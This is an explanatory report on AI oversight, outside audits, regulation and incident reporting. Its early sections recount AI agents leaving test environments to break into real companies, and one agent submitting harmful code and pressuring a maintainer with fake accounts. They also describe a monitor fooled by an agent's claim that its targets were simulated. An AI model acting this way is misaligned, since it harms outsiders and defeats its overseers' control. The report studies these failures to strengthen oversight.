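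Containment failed in four cases that Anthropic disclosed. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company explained that it had assumed the test computers had no internet connection, and had told the models so. The connection was in fact open, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that had built the tests. The instructions also set no limits on where the agent could look for the secret. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from a test by the same company:

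| Model | What it did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Entered the systems of a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | It recognised that the company was real but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed | The website that hosted the package removed it after about an hour |
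| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January 2026 | Anthropic discovered it in August |

The Opus 4.6 agent broke in after it could not abort its task. Testers plan for agents that won't stop, but agents also need a way to abandon a task. In the Mythos 5 case, switching off the model would not have removed the package from the 15 systems.

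Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a breakout in July. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to leave a closed test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases. By then it had been in touch with two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The first search missed a fourth case, so the company later scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

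Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted in Willison (2026) blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that gave the model internet access, and the company promised Fortune (2026) a full account. According to Willison, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test that Irregular ran. The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google are not independent, because all three developers relied on the same supplier.

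### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because models trained to behave well had not seemed to need the instruction. In some runs, a misconfigured task also made it seem that no permitted solution existed.

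AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. Agents took 19 actions beyond the test's limits, spread across ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent submitted harmful code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

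These actions began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The shutdown worked well, but it took three days for anyone to realise it was needed. One agent had also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so stopping only that agent would not have ended the activity.

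### What the replays found

During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They restarted the agent just before it submitted the harmful code, with simulated tools and no internet connection. They also edited the summary of earlier work that the agent used as its memory, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

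The agent attacked in every attempt the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. A developer therefore can't rely on asking a model whether an action would be wrong, because the model may answer correctly and still take the action.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the agent not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. An instruction can therefore prevent most attacks and still be too unreliable to serve as an off switch. The agent might, however, follow an instruction from the user or the developer more reliably than one in a summary.

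Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the attack was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in 1% or less. Low rates don't prove restraint, however. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its written reasoning suggests this was mostly because of practical obstacles. Newer Claude models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that they were being tested, and they might act differently when they don't suspect it. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake.

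The rates also depend heavily on the scenario. In Anthropic's own replication, the task's only solution lay outside the permitted area, and Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, although neither exceeded 1% in the British scenarios. Anthropic had first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but after these experiments it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

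### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused its cyber tests, then restarted them with more than one barrier. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that watches for agents trying to leave a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it detects either, the program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm before every test that the environment is closed and that the task has a permitted solution. Testers should write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), because a description may be false.

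When Anthropic tested its monitors on the old cases, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the agent's claim that the environment was simulated. This suggests the email assistant's monitor should compare each payment with the owner's rules and give little weight to the assistant's explanation. Alerting a person isn't always enough, as Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms.

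According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and redesigning the tests. It now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (AISI (2026)). A test involving the company Trajectory Labs fell short of this standard in October, when agents probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff, though they accessed no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. The European Commission reportedly plans to investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over their cases.

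### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article also requires makers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

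In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties for high-risk systems, as the Commission had proposed. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The law does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch. A bank whose staff approve every automated loan decision could have a trained overseer and a working stop button and still miss most mistakes. It should therefore test its staff with deliberately wrong decisions, as Dratsch and colleagues did with radiologists.

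Like Article 15, Article 14 probably doesn't cover the bill-paying assistant, so its maker wouldn't have to include a stop button. The general-purpose model inside the assistant may come under a different part of the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. This power is the closest thing in EU law to a public off switch, but a recall can't delete weights that people have already downloaded.

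## Having outsiders check the system

The maker of the email assistant can test it, limit it and give it a stop button, but customers have only the maker's word that any of this works. *Independent assurance* is a check of a system by someone other than its maker, with a published conclusion. The large majorities who want outside review of AI want something like this, but few pollsters have asked them how the check should work or what should happen to a product that fails it.

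### The steps of an outside check

Before a testing laboratory checks the assistant, the laboratory and the maker agree on the scope. They might include one version of the assistant, bills in English up to €500, and emails written by attackers, but leave out the security of the maker's servers. A maker that controls the scope can keep the weakest part of its product out of the check.

They then agree on how much access the laboratory gets. With an ordinary customer account, the laboratory can send the assistant bills and see what it pays. To find out why a payment went wrong, it also needs the assistant's logs, the maker's instructions to the model and time with the engineers. If the laboratory can switch off the email filter, it can test whether the model resists an attack without the filter.

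Next, the laboratory runs its own tests with bills the maker has never seen, so the maker can't have trained the assistant to handle them. By the rule of three, 3,000 payments without a mistake would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1 in 1,000. The laboratory's experts also try to trick the assistant with hidden instructions.

The laboratory can't repeat everything the maker has done, so it also reviews the maker's evidence. Suppose the maker reports 10,000 test payments without a mistake, but 50 of them were wrong. If the laboratory picks 300 records at random and compares each with the original bill, it has about a 78% chance of finding at least one error. With 1,000 records, the chance is over 99%. The comparison shows almost nothing if the maker picks the records.

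Accurate records can still fail to support the maker's conclusion. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

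The laboratory's conclusion should state which target the assistant met or missed, under what conditions, and what remains uncertain. The laboratory then publishes this conclusion along with any failed tests. After an update, somebody has to decide whether the result still holds or the laboratory should test again.

Outsiders also need to check repairs. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses that affected the working system, but METR had not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

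### What "independent review" could mean

People who ask for independent review could have at least four different checks in mind:

| Type of check | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the product | How did this version perform on these tasks? | Other tasks and later versions |
| Audit of procedures | Does the company do what it has promised to do? | Bad procedures that staff follow faithfully |
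| Certification | Does the product or company meet a written standard? | Dangers that the standard leaves out |
| Government approval | May the company sell the product? | Whatever the regulator failed to ask about |

A certificate can easily mislead customers. In January 2025, for example, Anthropic obtained one for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The certificate is evidence that the company had the required management processes, but not that Claude resists prompt injection.

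The polls' wording fits some of these checks better than others. Gallup asked about independent experts who test AI systems, which suggests a product test. Verasight's third-party review before release could be a product test or a step towards government approval. The demand that companies prove their systems safe before release comes closest to government approval, because a proof means little if nobody can reject it. The "independent third party" in the Melbourne survey could be a laboratory, an auditor or a certification body.

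A product test would help the assistant's owner most, since it measures wrong payments directly. But if the maker updates the assistant every month, an audit will stay valid longer, because the maker's procedures for testing updates change less often than the software.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually well-documented outside check. It covers how fast Anthropic's research is progressing, not malfunction or hacking, but it shows what an evaluator can learn with good access.

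According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, putting in the time of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed around fifteen of the company's staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it could use Anthropic's models for free. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

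Access to unreleased models made a considerable difference to this result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models made that argument hard to defend.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Halfway through METR's review, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. This shows that the company could narrow the scope after the work had begun, but not that it was hiding a bad answer, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question.

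### What a reader can check after redaction

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

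Readers can still check part of the argument. METR's main measurement, based on test scores, is that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, which a sceptical reader might reasonably prefer. METR had seen further evidence that it considered more informative, but readers can't tell whether that evidence would change their minds. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

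Redaction could do the same to a report on the email assistant. Suppose the laboratory concludes that the assistant gets fewer than one payment in 1,000 wrong, and the maker blacks out the number of test payments. The reader can't tell whether the assistant handled 3,000 payments without an error, which would support the conclusion, or only 300, which would not. The maker would have little reason to hide that number, but it would have a good reason to hide the exact wording of an email that fooled the assistant, at least until it had fixed the weakness.

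Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that published evidence lets outsiders judge the evaluators as well as the companies. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders can't tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one. Where secrecy is justified, somebody else could still read the full report in confidence. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should obtain METR's full report, which would give the public a second opinion without giving competitors the data.

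### How independent the evaluators are

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared evaluators placed inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, a power that banks don't have over their supervisors.

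METR's disclosures partly support this criticism. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Still, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had widened METR's access in October, three weeks before that review appeared. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team access like that of employees. A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*,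 adds that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These arrangements address some of the criticism, though access still depends on Anthropic's consent.

Being paid by the company it checks can also bias an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories in this group polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed. An AI company that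 chooses and pays its own auditor is in much the same position as the factories that kept the usual arrangement.

### Voluntary promises in the United States

Six American companies have promised to hire such auditors. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

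The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. On December 3, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company has until the end of the year to form its internal team and hire an auditor, and faces no penalty if it doesn't. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standards for internal controls aren't due until January. An auditor hired in December would therefore start work before the companies have agreed on the standards to use in the audit.

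The outside auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires their findings to be published. A company could keep every promise in the accord without telling its customers anything. The public would then have to trust that the auditors asked the right questions and that the board acted on the answers.

The US government also tests some models itself. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate new models before release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). These tests are an outside check, but the public can learn little from them without knowing the criteria. Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the White House decided not to publish an evaluation framework it had reviewed with developers.

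### Binding powers in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models without the developer's consent. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can appoint independent experts for an evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

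Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, including by attacking them, but they don't need the Commission's permission before releasing them. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, also calls for outside evaluators. It makes exceptions if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

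These powers may soon face their first serious test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December, because their agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. The Next Web reported in October, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such agent tests.

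Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market. This helps the companies in cases where the model was still unreleased. But the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into a real company is acting in the real world. The companies could reply that the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which wouldn't include an accident during a laboratory test. The Commission could probably make its case more easily for any model that was already on sale at the time.

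The rules for high-risk systems, which start in December 2027 at the earliest, require fewer outside checks than many people might expect. Makers of software for hiring or credit decisions will be able to assess their own products against the law's requirements. Outside certification bodies will mainly check some biometric systems and products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices.

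### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so developers might not know in advance what could get a model blocked. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which comes closest to meeting the demand for proof of safety. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. That would address Gyges's complaint that a company can withdraw access, but most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

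The rules and proposals differ most in who can stop a model, and when:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside check | Could the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary | An auditor whom the company hires | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Binding | The Commission, when it decides to investigate | Yes, after release |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 at the earliest | None for most uses | Yes, after release |
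| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Evaluations under a new regulator | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Evaluations and approval | Yes, before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Government evaluators inside the company | Yes |

These measures mainly cover the model inside the email assistant, and none of them would have outsiders routinely check the assistant itself. Even with a well-tested model, the assistant can pay the wrong plumber if its maker built the payment tool badly.

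### What aircraft and medical-device regulators can demand

An aviation authority must approve the design of a new type of airliner before anyone may sell tickets for flights on it. In the United States, the maker has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the aircraft meets published standards, and the agency can demand more analysis or send its own pilots to fly it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar power over the riskiest medical devices, such as pacemakers. The maker must provide reasonable assurance, usually through studies of patients, that the device is safe and effective.

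| Power | Aircraft (FAA) | Riskiest medical devices (FDA) | Most advanced AI, United States | Most advanced AI, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a product off the market until it passes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Demand further evidence by law | Yes | Yes | No general power | Yes |
| Decide whether risky trials may begin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Order a product out of use | Yes | Yes | No general power | Yes |

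The power to approve trials deserves more attention than it gets. A company needs permission to try a risky new device on patients, even before the device goes on sale. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI needed no such permission for the tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment. Requiring approval before release would not have prevented those break-ins, because they happened during testing.

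Approval regimes are also less strict than their reputation suggests. The maker of a medium-risk medical device usually has to show only that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FAA left much of the safety assessment of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand a new function that could push the nose down. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software and airlines could retrain their pilots. A regulator needs enough expertise to question the maker's evidence and the power to act when its own approval turns out to be wrong.

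### Whether approval should be mandatory

Waiting for approval can do harm. In February 2020, American laboratories that had developed their own coronavirus tests could not use them on patients without the FDA's authorisation, while the government's test kits were faulty. The agency relaxed the rule only on February 29. A similar wait for software repairs would be dangerous, because attackers began exploiting the PHP flaws before the repairs were public.

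A regulator can avoid the worst of these delays by letting developers release urgent security repairs first and reviewing them later. For routine updates, the FDA already lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI describe in advance which changes it plans, how it will test them and what results would be acceptable. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can release updates that stay within it without applying again. Under a similar arrangement, the assistant's maker could get advance approval to retrain it on new bill layouts, but would have to apply again before giving it access to savings accounts.

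Delay sometimes prevents harm, too. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the FDA kept asking for better evidence about thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were American.

Weak tests are a harder problem. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify. Approval based on poor tests could give the public false confidence and protect a developer from criticism. Cotra still thinks the world will probably need shared standards enforced across the industry, but she wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence first, so that the standards can be based on it.

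But an inspector can already check whether a test environment is closed, whether a payment limit works, and how often a fixed set of prompt injections succeeds. A regulator could make those checks mandatory now while treating the risk of losing control as an open research question. It would have to explain clearly that a product that passes has met only those requirements.

Approval may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and can wait longer for a decision. The FDA charges more than $500,000 to review an application for one of the riskiest devices, though small businesses pay about a quarter of that. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, especially small ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by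 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, so the advantage for large companies may be temporary. However, an approval requirement would be a higher barrier than the privacy rules were.

Lawmakers can exempt small developers, or apply the rules only to models that took enormous computing power to train. The assistant's maker would then need no approval, since it uses another company's model. But training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year, so a small developer may soon be able to build what only the largest companies can build today. A threshold based on what a model can do would adapt to this better than one based on its developer's size, but the regulator would need reliable tests to apply it.

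## Reporting failures and paying for harm

Even a well-tested assistant will sometimes pay the wrong person. Somebody then has to notice the mistake, find out what caused it, tell the people affected, repair the fault and decide who bears the loss. The public wants clear accountability at every step, and each step depends on the one before it. For example, an owner who can't show that the assistant caused a loss will struggle to get the money back.

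### Noticing a failure and finding its cause

If a fraudster emails the owner an invoice in the plumber's name with a different account number, and the assistant pays €480, the owner may notice only when the real plumber sends a reminder a month later. Developers can also be slow to notice failures. Anthropic did not discover a January break-in until August.

To find the cause, the maker needs a log of the email as the model received it, the model's version, the stored notes it used and every command it sent to the payment tool. Engineers can then replay the case. If the assistant pays the invoice in 90 of 100 replays, but in only 2 of 100 after they delete a line of hidden text, the hidden text almost certainly caused the payment. If the assistant pays just as often without that line, the forged invoice was enough to cause the payment, and the maker should improve the check on account numbers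 instead of the defences against prompt injection.

### The outages of November 2026

Without such records, people tend to blame whatever worries them at the time. Several large computer systems failed within a week in November 2026, and suspicion soon fell on AI. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, described panic buying under a title that took AI's role for granted. The explanations that emerged were more ordinary:

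| Date | What failed | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft 365, including email | A defect in a network update from July |
| November 13 | The network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which stopped flights nationwide for over four hours | A technician forced through a change to a router on a faulty line |
| November 16 | Payments at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
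| November 17 | Apple's App Store and music service | An internal update |
| November 17 | The National Security Agency's internal classified network | Repairs to the PHP flaws |

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. Apple and JPMorgan gave few details, so outsiders can't tell whether AI helped write the faulty software.

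Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the parties may still disagree about it. After the national ground stop in November, the FAA's administrator told Congress on December 1 that a contractor's technician had not realised a fibre-optic line was faulty. The contractor blamed two incompatible types of router, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). When a similar failure grounded flights in 2023, people feared a cyberattack, but contract workers had deleted critical files by mistake.

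AI had an indirect part in the National Security Agency's outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that some systems had not restarted properly after the agency repaired the PHP flaws, which AI had helped researchers find. *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the trouble lasted three days. No AI system malfunctioned or came under attack. A PHP developer had noticed signs of one flaw in 2024, so AI probably affected when the repair happened more than whether it happened. To be consistent, anyone who counts this outage as "caused by AI" should also give AI credit if the repair prevented any attacks.

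### Who has to be told

When an AI agent breaks into someone else's system, its developer may be the only one who knows. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its model had hacked three companies, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

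No federal law in the United States clearly requires developers to report such break-ins. The main reporting rules for AI come from the EU and from individual states:

| Rule | Threshold | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, for the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | A "serious incident" | 2 to 15 days, depending on type and severity | Usually a national authority | In practice, probably from December 2027 |
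| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

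Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour deadline, which also takes effect at the beginning of 2027.

The EU has delayed the duties for high-risk systems in chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in another chapter and keeps its original start date of August 2026. But it binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have also been postponed.

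The reporting thresholds are high. Under the EU's definition, a serious incident must involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's definition includes loss of control over a model, but only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-in so far has clearly met the state laws' threshold.

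OpenAI has reported some incidents to the EU anyway, including one in which thousands of its agents allegedly took over a little-used German wiki in May. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died and no infrastructure failed. The EU's voluntary code of practice may have made the decision to report easier, because it states that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". But OpenAI had not formally reported another incident, known as RubyGems, when Euractiv published *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission therefore can't rely on the reports it receives to know how many incidents occur.

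The code of practice also sets deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that none of these deadlines covers an event like the one at the wiki.

The €480 payment falls far below all these thresholds. Even if a million owners each lost €480 on the same day, the damage would be less than the $1 billion that California's law uses to define a catastrophic risk. Other laws are more relevant. If the assistant sends bank statements to a stranger, EU data-protection law normally gives the company responsible for the data 72 hours to tell the authority, and requires it to tell the customers if the risk to them is high. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of software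 products to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. None of these laws requires the maker to publish how many bills the assistant pays wrongly.

### Why incident databases don't measure failure rates

Anyone can look up reported failures in public databases. The AI Incident Database, which includes Bruno Lemos's data loss, has editors who review reports, mostly from the news. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than the year before. The OECD's monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles.

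That increase doesn't show that AI systems became less reliable. The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose assistants make one billion payments in a year and the database gains 20 entries about wrong ones. The next year, they make five billion payments and it gains 50. New entries rose by 150%, but entries per billion payments halved. If journalists also became twice as likely to report a wrong payment, the failure rate would have fallen to a quarter of the first year's. Nobody knows what share of failures become public, and it probably differs a lot between a deleted database and a late gas bill.

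One entry can also cover a single victim or a million, and editors have to decide whether AI caused an event before anyone has finished investigating it. The databases are more useful as collections of examples than for estimating failure rates. The assistant's maker could read the entry on Lemos's data and check that its own tests can't reach live accounts. To estimate a failure rate, it would need to count both failures and uses, as Waymo does with crashes and miles.

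### What made aviation reporting work

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash weeks before. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

The FAA set up a programme for reporting such near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

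If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA normally imposes no penalty, provided the pilot has not broken the rules in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and air traffic controllers, remove identifying details, send warnings to whoever can fix the problem and publish lessons in a newsletter, so pilots can see that reporting leads to repairs. The protection from penalties and pilots' trust in NASA both seem important, though no experiment has separated their effects. Because the reports are voluntary, they don't measure how often mistakes happen any better than the AI databases do.

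Copying this for AI would be harder. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a report without names could still reveal which company it concerned. AI engineers have no licence to lose and more reason to fear dismissal, so California's SB 53, which protects some employees who report serious dangers, may matter more than immunity from a regulator. The EU code's wider category of near misses mostly affects what developers track and reassess themselves, so other companies may never learn of a near miss.

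### Repairing the fault and its consequences

Returning to an earlier version of the software is often the fastest repair, but Microsoft couldn't quickly reverse the July update that caused its Microsoft 365 outage in November, so its engineers had to write a new one. The July update had passed its load tests because they focused on weaker machines, while the defect was worse on newer ones. It did no visible harm until November, when traffic rose while almost 14% of server capacity was out of service. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive within two hours. As engineers worked on the new update, waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted.

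The assistant's maker could face the same problem if a fault appears months after an update. The maker should know which old versions still work with the bank's current systems, and test its repair on a few assistants first. It also has to correct what the fault left behind, such as the fraudster's account number in the assistant's notes. If it searches the logs and finds that 300 other assistants have sent money to the same account, it should warn the owners and their banks at once.

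### Who pays for the forged invoice

If nobody else is legally responsible, the owner loses the €480. Four companies might have to pay instead:

| Company | Argument for making it pay | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's maker | It didn't compare the account number with earlier bills | The owner may have to prove carelessness |
| The model's developer | The model obeyed hidden text | No developer can prevent every prompt injection |
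| The email provider | It delivered a message with a forged sender | No filter catches every forgery |
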